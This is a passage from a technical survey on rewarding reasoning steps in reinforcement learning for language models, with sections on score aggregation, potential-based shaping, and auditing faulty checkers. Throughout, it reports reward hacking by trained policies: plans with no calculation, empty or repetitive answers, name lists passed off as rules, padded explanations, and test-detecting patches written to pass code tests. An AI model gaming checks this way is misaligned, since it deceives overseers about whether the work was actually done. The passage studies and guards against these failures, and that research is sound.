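and then sums the new scores as usual. With T = 0.1, the third step in the example gets practically all the weight. The new scores are 0, 0, −0.6 and 0 to several decimal places, and their sums reproduce the last row of the table. With T = 1, the weights are more even, and the returns are −0.01, −0.12, −0.23 and 0.11. Cheng and colleagues got their best results with T = 0.1. Values ten times smaller and ten times larger both lowered the benchmark average by 2.8 points.

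They trained a step scorer on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels, then used the scorer to train three models on about 8,000 competition problems. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. In the last column, the policy also received a reward for correct final answers on about 800 of the problems, a randomly chosen tenth.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Min-form step scores only | Min-form step scores and some outcome rewards |
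|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, with or without the outcome rewards. By update 80, the benchmark average was about 30%, well below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the min-form return, training was stable for at least 200 updates, and the policy matched the accuracy of outcome-only training on one benchmark after about 30% as many updates. Some of this difference may come from scale, since summed returns are larger and grow with length. Cheng and colleagues did not train with an average or a product, so their results favour the minimum only over the sum.

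The highest average, 53.3%, depends heavily on one small benchmark. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, the combined reward reached 82.5% and the outcome reward 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the combined reward averaged 46.0% and the outcome reward 45.3%. The combined reward's advantage is more convincing for the other two models, where it is still about 3.5 points without AMC23. All the figures come from the best saved version of each model, so the results for training on step scores alone don't show that those runs later broke down.

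### Three hacks and a sudden collapse

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their policies exploited the step scores. Each has a different cause.

The first shortcut is planning without solving. When asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, one policy wrote seven steps with headings, such as combining constants and applying known identities, but never calculated anything. The scorer gave planning steps higher scores than attempted calculations, which can be wrong, and adding up the step scores widened the gap. The min-form return largely prevented this.

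In another case, the policy stopped writing blank lines, which the scorer treated as the ends of steps, so its whole answer counted as a single step. This happened because Cheng and colleagues had tried a baseline that subtracted the average step reward of the other responses once for every step. If that average is 0.1, a response with ten steps loses 1.0, while a response with one step loses only 0.1. They replaced it with a baseline counted over tokens and divided by a fixed maximum length, which does not depend on where the policy breaks its lines.

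The last shortcut is answering with no steps at all. The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, much like the collapse to an empty opening sentence in the experiments of Tiwari and colleagues. This happened in every run that relied on step scores alone. In one run it began at update 270, when the step reward rose and the share of right answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the scorer's design. The scorer rates each step from left to right, without access to what follows, so a harmless remark gets a good score even if nothing comes after it. When the lowest step score sets the total, adding steps cannot raise it. Rewarding right answers on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent the shortcut. Cheng and colleagues also suggest scorers that write out a judgement before giving a score, but leave that to future work.

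A fourth failure came from the final-answer check. In a separate run with doubled step rewards, the policy began at update 361 to write long, highly repetitive responses that ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and by update 365 both reward and accuracy had collapsed. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these wrongly accepted responses caused the collapse. They tried using a repetition detector to score such responses 0, but this did not help much because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. The timing fits their explanation, but the failed repair leaves some doubt, and the doubled step rewards may have contributed.

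### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers encountered the problem of accumulating rewards long before language models. In a lecture on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a move towards the goal gives an extra 3. Moving forward and then back gives (3 − 1) − 1 = +1, so a rider who repeats this for long enough gets more reward than one who reaches the goal.

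Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the condition that rules this out. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and make the extra reward for moving from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. In the bicycle example, a step back now costs the 3 points that the step forward earned. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. They also proved that no other reward of this kind guarantees this in every environment.

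The condition is easy to apply to text. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and γ is usually 1. The extra rewards for a trace then add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = Φ(finished trace) − Φ(prompt).

All the intermediate terms cancel, so no policy can increase the total by going round in circles. Single steps can still earn reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. For tasks that end, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the potential must also be zero in every final state. The total is then −Φ(prompt) for every trace, good or bad.

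In the crate problem, let the potential be 0.5 times the number of correct steps so far. The sound trace earns 0.5 for 3 × 12 = 36 and 0.5 for 36 − 6 = 30, then loses 1 when the potential returns to zero at the end, for a total of 0. The lucky trace, whose two wrong steps cancel out, neither earns nor loses anything, so its total is also 0.

If GRPO uses one total per trace, these extra rewards therefore do not change the advantages. Potential-based rewards can still speed up algorithms that estimate the value of intermediate states, as Ng and colleagues intended. But a reward that meets their condition cannot favour a sound trace over one that reached the same answer by luck.

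Rule-checked rewards do not meet the condition, and their designers would not want them to. The clinical-trial checker of Pronesti and colleagues scores steps precisely so that sound and lucky traces get different step scores. Gao and colleagues' Delta rule also fails the condition, because its step rewards add up to the first step's score, which varies between traces. Designers who reward steps in these ways give up the theorem's guarantee and have to look for shortcuts themselves.

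### Fixed lists, open lists and weights

With a fixed list of steps, a model can't raise its score by adding more steps. The guideline for randomisation has four named steps, so a fifth has no reference to match and earns nothing. Writing longer free text under a step doesn't raise the score either.

When a trace can list any number of steps, a model can raise its score by adding easy ones. If a checker scores the share of equations that are true, a trace with one true and one false equation gets 0.5, and adding eight equations like 1 + 1 = 2 raises it to 0.9. The chess study's test on grade-school word problems used this kind of check, and the share of correct equations rose sharply while answer accuracy barely changed. The model could have made fewer errors or written more easy equations, and the share alone doesn't show which.

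The logic checker of Zhang and colleagues rejects repetitions and empty truths, which removes the easiest padding, but it still credits valid conclusions that the answer never uses. Under their formula, an unused step that passes every test gets an advantage of at least +0.9, apart from minor adjustments, so the policy can learn to write more such steps.

One remedy is to credit each useful item only once. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does something similar with a neural measure, crediting a step only if it makes the correct answer more likely than every earlier step did. A rule checker could do the same with a list of required facts. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that one-time bonuses stop rewards from accumulating but can still change which course of action is best. Another remedy is to subtract credit for irrelevant items,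 which *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) recommends to counter padding with cited reasons.

Repeated credit can also cause trouble when every score is right. The Sokoban solver of Yuan and colleagues gives +1 for a move that begins a shortest solution from the current position and 0 for a harmless detour. A player six moves from the end earns 6 by the direct route, but 16 by first stepping away and back ten times, because each return earns +1. Yuan and colleagues avoid this version of the bicycle problem by crediting each action only with its own reward. An algorithm that also credited each action with the rewards that came after it would encourage the detours.

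Many designers choose weights that sum to one. This caps the total step reward if the list is fixed and the weights cover the whole trace. If the weights sum to one within each step, the total still grows with the number of steps.

A cap does not prevent the policy from earning its credit on easy items. In the worked example for the clinical-trial checker, copying the four step names from the prompt earns half of all the step credit. A cap also does not determine how missing claims are scored. Suppose three claims have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy gets only the first one wrong. It scores 0.5. If it omits that claim instead, it still scores 0.5 when the checker counts missing claims as 0, but it scores 1 when the checker divides by the total weight of the claims present. Dividing by the sum of the weights is common. *P2S* (2026), for example, does it for a weighted average in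 which later steps count more. This division is safe only if the policy cannot choose which items enter the sum.

Even with a cap on the step reward, training can still favour a less accurate policy. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and all the steps together are worth at most 0.5, so that every trace with a right answer scores higher than every trace with a wrong one. A policy that is right 80% of the time and averages 0.1 on its steps has an expected reward of 0.9. One that is right 50% of the time and always earns the full 0.5 for its steps has an expected reward of 1.0, so training would favour it. Also, in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong, GRPO's rescaling cancels any reduction in the step weights.

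## How coded rules depart from the rules intended, and how to find out before training

Step scores can be wrong before anyone adds them up, because a written rule becomes a reward in several stages. Programmers turn the rule into code, someone supplies reference labels, a parser extracts claims from the trace, and a test accepts or rejects each claim. Researchers have documented errors at each stage, and developers can find many of these errors before training starts.

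### Two versions of Cochrane's tool

Cochrane has published two tools for judging the risk of bias in randomised trials, and the decision trees of Pronesti and colleagues seem to mix them. Huang, Tang and colleagues explain the difference in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026). With the older tool, reviewers judge the risk in each domain directly and quote the sentences that support their judgement. The newer tool, RoB 2, has five domains and 22 signalling questions, which reviewers answer with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no", "no information" or "not applicable". An official algorithm then turns the answers into a proposed risk level for each domain.

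The VPRM preprint cites RoB 2 as the source of its trees, but its first six types of bias fit the older tool better. They are random sequence generation, allocation concealment, blinding of participants and staff, blinding of outcome assessors, incomplete outcome data and selective reporting. The older tool has six domains in the data of Huang and colleagues, while RoB 2 has five. Huang and colleagues also class RoBBR, which supplied some of the VPRM training examples, as older-tool data. The preprint's sample entry, the Crohn's disease trial, mixes terms from the two tools. It names the bias "Random sequence generation (selection bias)" but defines it as "Bias arising from the randomization process", which is how the preprint describes the RoB 2 domain.

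If the reviewers used the older tool, they assigned risk levels without an algorithm, so no official decision tree exists for those levels. The VPRM trees would then be a reconstruction, and the reviewers' judgements might not match them.

The tree for randomisation also tests for baseline imbalance, which the preprint's description of the domain omits. The description covers whether the report explains the randomisation, how random the method was, and whether anyone could predict the sequence. The added test can change a properly randomised trial's rating from low to high risk, although differences in baseline characteristics have a separate type, H.

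The allowed labels give a trace few ways to report missing information. A VPRM trace has to call a baseline imbalance either "likely" or "none", even if the report has no table of baseline characteristics. In one of the preprint's illustrations, a trace labels the predictability of the sequence "unclear". That label isn't allowed, so it counts as a mistake, and the trace gets 0.66 for its three labels. This kind of reward teaches the policy to give a definite label even when the report doesn't support one.

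Questions that do not apply cause a similar problem, because the VPRM vocabulary lacks the answer that RoB 2 provides for them. If a report does not explain the randomisation, the tree immediately returns moderate risk. The prompt still requires a label for the method, so part of the reward depends on whether the policy's guess matches the guess in the reference.

Such coding errors are easy to look for because the trees for all nine types of bias together allow only 144 combinations of labels. A specialist in trial methods could use the official guidance to assign a risk level to each combination, without seeing the code, and then compare the results with the code's output. Outsiders can do this only for randomisation, the one type whose code the preprint includes. They would also need to know how often trained reviewers agree on these judgements, which the preprint does not report. If reviewers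 often rate the same trial differently, some disagreement between the tree and the reviewers is unavoidable.

Huang and colleagues coded the official RoB 2 algorithm to test ten language models. They compared each model's direct judgement of a domain with the level the algorithm derived from that model's answers, much as Pronesti and colleagues measure coherence. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised which questions applied 98.9% of the time, and its domain judgements matched the derived level 87.6% of the time, but its consistency over the whole procedure was only 45.1%.

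Huang and colleagues attribute this drop to compounding errors, and the match rates for the five domains do multiply to 47%. But most of the drop comes from one domain, whose match rate is 58%. Without it, the product would be 81%. Eight of the ten models did worst in that domain. When many models depart from a coded rule in the same place, developers should check the rule and its wording before blaming the models.

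### Reference labels written to fit a verdict

Llama 3.1 405B generated the reference labels for the VPRM reward. Its prompt contained the trial report, the permitted labels, the reviewers' risk level and an instruction to write a trace "to justify the ground truth value". Because the labels were written to justify a known answer, they might differ from those someone would write from the report alone.

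For a low-risk trial, these references can add almost no information. In the randomisation tree, the low level alone determines all four labels, so anyone can fill them in without opening the report. The step scores then duplicate the outcome reward.

In other cases the references could be false. Suppose reviewers learn from a trial's investigators that a computer generated the sequence, which the published report does not mention, and so rate the risk as low. To justify this rating, the annotating model has to write "reported" and "random". A policy that reads the report carefully writes "not_reported" and loses credit.

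Two master's students in language processing checked 20 randomly chosen examples. They accepted every sequence of steps and 96.7% of the labels. Each example has three or four labels, so they found about two errors among 60 to 80 labels. A sample of this size is compatible with a true error rate from under 1% to about 10%. If errors are independent, about one in eight four-step reference traces contains a wrong label at an error rate of 3.3%, and about one in three does at 10%. The students also saw the model's labels and rationales, so they were more likely to agree with the labels than if they had labelled the reports themselves.

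A deterministic comparison with such references guarantees consistent scores, but the labels may still be wrong about the trial. A wrong label affects the score of every trace about that trial in the same direction, which means 48 traces with three passes through the data and 16 traces per prompt. If a judge read each trace afresh instead, its errors might partly cancel out.

Developers could estimate the damage by having a second annotator label a sample of reports without knowing the risk level, then counting how many labels differ. They could also run the decision tree on all the reference labels to find examples where its result differs from the reviewers' judgement. Pronesti and colleagues report neither test.

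### Correct answers that the parser rejects

A correct rule with a correct reference still fails if the program cannot recognise a right answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with three widely used programs that compare a model's final answer with a reference. They used GPT-4o to decide which answers were equivalent to the reference, after confirming on 1,000 examples that it nearly always agreed with human annotators.

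Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the program accepts. The table covers two sets of mathematics problems and WebInstruct-Verified, a broader set that includes physics and finance.

| Answer checker | Recall, MATH | Recall, Skywork-OR1 | Recall, WebInstruct-Verified | Precision, WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
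| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

An accepted answer is almost certainly right, but on the broad dataset the programs reject between 42% and 65% of correct answers. One program rejected 45° because the reference was π/4. In another case, the reference used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and the rejected answer gave the same quantity as a fraction. The programs rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the harder problems that only those models solve.

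In GRPO, the effect of wrongly rejecting an answer depends on the rest of its group. Suppose all four responses to a question are correct, but two give π/4 and two give 45°. If the checker accepts only one form, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and GRPO reinforces that notation. If the checker rejects every correct answer to a problem, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from solving it.

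False rejections also make rewards scarcer on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem one time in eight, a group of eight responses contains a correct answer 66% of the time. If the checker accepts only 47% of correct answers, independently of each other, only 38% of groups receive any reward. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, training still moves the policy toward correct answers on average, as the formula of Rad and colleagues implies, because only correct answers are rewarded.

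The measured harm to training was moderate. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on WebInstruct-Verified and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy rose from 36.4% to 41.4% with the Hugging Face checker alone, and to 45.0% when a neural judge rechecked every answer the rules had rejected.

But adding a second check by a neural judge can also make results worse. With a different judge, which Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned, accuracy ended at 35.9%, slightly below the untrained model. In their mathematics runs with this judge, the policy learned to answer with a single bracket or a long string of gibberish, which the judge accepted. A mathematics run with a third judge, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, showed no sign of hacking.

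Recall is easy to measure before training. Developers can collect correct answers from a model at least as strong as the one they intend to train, run the checker on them, and read the answers it rejects.

### Lists that pass for rules

A checker can also accept solutions that its designers never intended. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with puzzles about trains. The prompt describes each train's cars and gives its direction, east or west. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car", and write it in a logic programming language.

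The obvious checker applies the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether every direction comes out right. A list of the eastbound trains also passes this test. If train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west, the answer "train 0 goes east" is consistent with both facts without explaining them. Some models gave a list that looked like a rule, for example by writing that a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or any of several other cars identified by name.

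Helff and colleagues tell the two kinds of answer apart by renaming every train and car, leaving colours and other attributes unchanged, and applying the same answer to the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one.

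On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 took 4 shortcuts and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took 368. GPT-5 mini took none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Models that, as far as is known, were not trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards took none.

Helff and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is responsible, but the comparison alone is weak evidence. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two of the three open models known to have had such training, both versions of OLMo-3, also took no shortcuts. The third, OLMo-3.1, had longer reinforcement learning and took 13.

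Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 updates, one with the obvious checker and one with the renaming checker. With the obvious checker, the scores on original and renamed puzzles separated after about 250 updates and ended roughly 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale, while the scores did not separate with the renaming checker. Each condition had a single run, but the runs differed only in the reward.

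Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A model could still describe each eastbound train by its full set of attributes and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would pass the renaming test, but it would be no more of a rule than a list of names. Testing the answer on new trains that follow the same hidden rule would catch more of these cases.

### Attacking a checker before the policy does

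Developers can also search systematically for unintended solutions. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs. Ray generated wrong answers of known types and ran each through two checkers, one faulty and one strict. Any answer that only the faulty checker accepts is a possible exploit.

The most useful result is a count of the wrong answers still accepted after each check is added. A mathematics checker that took the first number in the response as the answer accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marker before the final answer reduced this to 28. A check for contradictory final answers removed none of those 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed all of them. For structured commands to software tools, it took five further checks to reduce the number of wrong commands accepted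 from 437 of 500 to zero.

Ray planted the faults and wrote the strict checkers with those faults in mind, which partly explains the zeros. The experiments also used a fixed pool of answer templates and no language model. They show how quickly trial and error can find a known kind of fault (two attempts were enough in 94 of 100 mathematics trials), but not how often real checkers have such faults.

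In a test of existing software, a public mathematics checker accepted all ten answers in which the right value appeared in the prose but not as a marked final answer. This is an error if the designers require a marked answer. A stricter checker rejected those ten and accepted all 40 correct answers. A third program, for checking structured data, rejected all 80 wrong inputs, but only because it could not parse any of them. It would still get a perfect score in an audit that counts only false acceptances.

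*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) attacked the checkers in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. For 49 of these tasks, Rajan prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Its patches passed on 14 tasks, but on three of those the only passing patches were the correct fix. If Rajan had not compared the patches with the reference fix, the audit would have reported that 28.6% of tasks were hacked instead of 22.4%.

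With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the rate rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. The rate therefore depends on both the tests and the attacker, so an audit with a weak attacker provides little evidence about a policy that is stronger than the attacker or becomes stronger during training.

These rates count patches that behave differently from the reference on some input, which does not always make them wrong. On 8.2% of tasks with the weaker attacker and 21.8% with the stronger one, the difference appeared on an input mentioned in the bug report. Some patches were plainly cheats. One checked the call stack for two particular test functions and left out the fix only when it found them.

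Wrong patches also turn up when nobody is trying to cheat. Rajan examined 873 solutions from the data used to train a coding model, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 19.4% differed from the reference on an input described in the task, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. That share rises to 10.5% if it includes every case that either this reviewer or a second model judged wrong. No person labelled the cases.

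Repairing the tests was harder than finding the gaps. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests to block the exploits, but 61.9% of them also failed on the reference fix. A model judge reported seven tasks as repaired, but only one was. Running each new test on both the reference fix and the exploit shows whether the repair works, without a judge.

A test that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct solutions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-Gym, a large collection of training tasks. When a language model flagged a detail that a test might check too narrowly, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the reference in that detail. This method found tests that rejected a correct fix in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks. Strengthening tests can introduce the same error. *Patch correctness in automated program repair*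 (2026) describes a project that added tests to SWE-bench Verified and then found, in 53 of the 500 tasks, new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch.

Step checkers also need to be tested on both valid and invalid traces. A checker tested only on invalid traces will end up rejecting too much. The valid traces need to include more than the reference trace, because testing with that alone misses every other valid route.

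### A faulty judge or a faulty rubric

A reward can go wrong because the rule is bad or because the rule was misapplied. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these apart. They trained models on medical and scientific questions using rubrics, lists of weighted criteria for each question. A language model judged which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

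To find errors of judgement, researchers had three stronger models apply the same rubric to the same responses. Among the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit since the last checkpoint, they measured the share that all three models rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Often the judge had given credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part.

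To find errors in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained model from the strong-judge medical run with the untrained model. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained one for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

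The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require accuracy or the absence of something carried 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with rebalanced rubrics, so the evidence for this explanation is only correlational. Their final arbiters are also language models, though these agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other.

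A rule checker removes most of the first problem but leaves the second. The chess checker, for example, credits each required claim that is accurate but subtracts nothing for false statements elsewhere in the trace. Developers can test for this before training by asking experts to rank some traces without seeing the rules, then comparing that ranking with the checker's scores.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

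Some rules are missing from the code because the task description doesn't state them. For example, only the company's policy may say that an agent handling a refund must ask for confirmation first and report back afterwards. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent writes the checker for each task and can look up such requirements in a library of 19,603 rules. The system also tells the coding agent what evidence the checker will receive and gives it nine principles for writing checks, but no reference solution.

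Zhang, Bai and colleagues measured how well the generated checkers agreed with official ones, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On simulated customer service, agreement was 0.787 with the full system and 0.472 without the library.

Only 775 of the library's rules cover airlines and banking, the subjects of the customer-service tasks, while about 96% of the library concerns finance and law. Those 775 rules came from the same benchmark as the tasks, though the airline rules came from tasks outside the evaluation. The result shows that relevant rules help, but not whether a general library would help in a new domain.

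Adding more rules also requires restraint in applying them. Without the nine principles, the coding agent wrote extra checks that rejected correct work, so agreement fell to 0.250, below the 0.563 it reached with none of the additions. Even the full system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on a set of command-line tasks. Official checkers tended to make the opposite error, accepting wrong solutions. Nobody has yet trained a model against the generated checkers.

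Before using the official checkers as a standard, *Veritas* put them through a set of tests that would suit any rule checker:

- The checker accepts the reference solution.
- It accepts some candidates and rejects others.
- Deleting any one of its checks changes the verdict on at least one candidate.
- People settle every case where the verdict contradicts the candidate's intended label.
- Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

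The deletion test is especially informative because a rule whose removal changes nothing is either redundant or untested. In the VPRM tree for randomisation, the rule for baseline imbalance affects only one of the 16 label combinations, that of a properly randomised trial with a likely imbalance. Example traces that omit this combination would not show whether the rule works.

Audits of this kind still miss faults. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large training run whose developers audited their environments before launch, then merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct fix in the project's version history, where the model could find it.

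## Training against a faulty checker: which errors are exploited and which are harmless

Developers need the true reward of a policy's responses to find out whether it exploits a checker's errors, but in most domains nobody can compute that reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, by Arunkumar V and colleagues, uses a task where a program can compute it. They trained models against deliberately damaged versions of that program and scored the same responses with the intact version.

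### Reasons that a program can list

The task is to explain the decisions of access policies, which determine whether an AI agent may take an action such as sending an email. Each policy is an ordered list of rules. A request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role, the authentication level and whether the content contains credentials. Each feature has only a few values, so there are 124,416 possible requests, and a program can compute the decision for all of them in advance.

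The language model receives a request, the complete access policy and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. Another program extracts the features that the explanation cites. Because the decision comes first, the explanation is not a reasoning trace in the usual sense, but scoring its reasons raises the same problems as scoring steps.

A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a rule blocks unauthenticated users from sending credentials to a public website, and no other rule can override it. For a request that breaks this rule, the authentication level, the credentials and the destination are together sufficient. They are a minimal sufficient reason if no smaller subset is sufficient. A request that breaks two rules can have two such reasons. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets,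 so a program can test them all.

Let E be the set of features that an explanation cites, and U the set of features that appear in at least one minimal sufficient reason. The explanation's precision and recall are

P = (number of features in both E and U) / (number of features in E)

R = the largest share of any one minimal sufficient reason that E contains.

The true reward is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. It measures faithfulness to the access policy, an external rule, and not to the process by which the model wrote the explanation.

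One explanation from late in a training run cites eight features: the user's role, the missing authentication, the scope, the email tool, personal data, credentials, the public destination and earlier violations. Only three of them matter to the decision, so precision is 3/8 = 0.375. Recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.375 / 1.375 ≈ 0.55. But the values of the eight features determine the decision, so a checker that tests only for sufficiency gives the explanation full marks. The five irrelevant features are padding, as unnecessary steps would be, but they don't lower the score, and citing more features makes it less likely that a relevant one is missing.

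### Seven faulty checkers

Arunkumar V and colleagues built seven kinds of faulty checker, each with one defect, and measured the defects before training. They wrote test explanations that cite known features, such as all the relevant ones, half of them or all ten, and compared each checker's scores with the true rewards, first for a single access policy and later for the policies in the training data. The average gap in the table is the checker's score minus the true reward for the training-data policies, so it is positive for an optimistic checker and negative for a pessimistic one.

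| Checker | What it does | Selection error, single access policy | Selection error, training data | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.453 | +0.163 |
| Sufficiency | Tests whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.209 | +0.185 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.132 | 0.193 | +0.052 |
| Noise, 5% | Flips at random whether each feature counts as cited | 0.043 | 0.080 | −0.027 |
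| Noise, 15% | The same | 0.143 | 0.192 | −0.060 |
| Noise, 30% | The same | 0.308 | 0.351 | −0.117 |
| Coarse categories | Treats some related features as one | 0.030 | 0.036 | +0.020 |
| Missing rule | Uses the access policy with one rule deleted | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.066 | −0.083 |
| Language-model judge | Has a language model identify the cited features | – | 0.090 | −0.067 |

Selection error is the probability that the checker gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. For example, suppose a decision has one minimal reason, consisting of four features. An explanation that cites two of the four has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.67. One that cites all ten features has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and a true reward of 0.57. The sufficiency checker gives the second explanation full marks and, unless two features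 happen to be enough, gives the first a lower score, so it ranks the worse explanation higher.

The outcome-only checker's error of 0.504 comes mostly from ties, because nearly all the test explanations state the right decision. Ties give GRPO no training signal. A checker that ranked explanations at random would also have an error of about 0.5, but it would push the policy in random directions.

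A checker can get many decisions wrong and still rank explanations well. Deleting the most influential rule changed the decision for 10.1% of all requests, but the selection error was only 0.042.

### Padding, saturation and noise

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B for 150 updates with groups of eight explanations. The model had already learned from example explanations and started with a true reward of 0.731 on 96 requests from four access policies outside the training data. The table gives the final true reward on the same requests. Cells with two figures show the results of two runs.

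| Checker used in training | Final true reward | Updates without signal (of 150) | Features cited, early and late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 75 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Outcome only | 0.714 | 137 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.821 | 0 | 4.7 to 3.8 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
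| Noise, 30% | 0.641 | 0 | 5.1 to 4.5 |
| Coarse categories | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 | 6.2 to 4.2, 4.0 to 5.4 |
| Missing rule | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 26 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

Training with the exact checker raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. With the sufficiency checker, the proxy reward ended at 0.940 in the first run while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy hacked the reward by citing more features. Its explanations also became shorter, from 65 words to 57, so monitoring only length would not have revealed the hacking. The recall-only checker has a different formula but also ignores irrelevant features, and the policy exploited it in the same way.

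With the outcome-only checker, every explanation soon earned full marks, and 137 of the 150 updates had no signal. This was almost unavoidable, because the prompt already contains the decision and the policy only has to repeat it. Outcome rewards for hard mathematics problems would take much longer to saturate, so the result is more relevant to easy step checks, such as a reward for copying step names from the prompt.

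Random noise weakened the training signal. At a noise rate of 15%, the checker misreads at least one of the ten features in 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The proxy reward did not rise above the true reward, so the policy was not hacking the checker. The runs with 15% and 30% noise still ended between 0.641 and 0.678, a loss as large as the one from padding. Some of this loss may be due to the training procedure. In an earlier version with a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of updates, the run with 15% noise fell to 0.083, but one run with the exact checker also fell to 0.401.

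Neither the missing rule nor the language-model judge did measurable harm. If the checker has the wrong decision for a request, it can mark down every explanation of that request by the same amount, and this shared penalty cancels out. Coarse categories were nearly harmless, though one of the two runs that used them ended 0.065 below the average for the exact checker. The two runs with the exact checker differed from each other by 0.067, so that gap may be chance.

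The judge's result also shows that optimism depends on the text being scored. The judge was optimistic on the explanations that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, giving an average of 0.884 against a true reward of 0.731, but it was pessimistic on the test explanations. Arunkumar V and colleagues had informally expected hacking because of the optimistic scores, but the audit correctly predicted that the judge would be harmless.

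### From selection error to damage

To connect the audit with the training results, they defined damage as the average final true reward of the exact runs minus that of the run in question. They then fitted

damage ≈ β × s × u,

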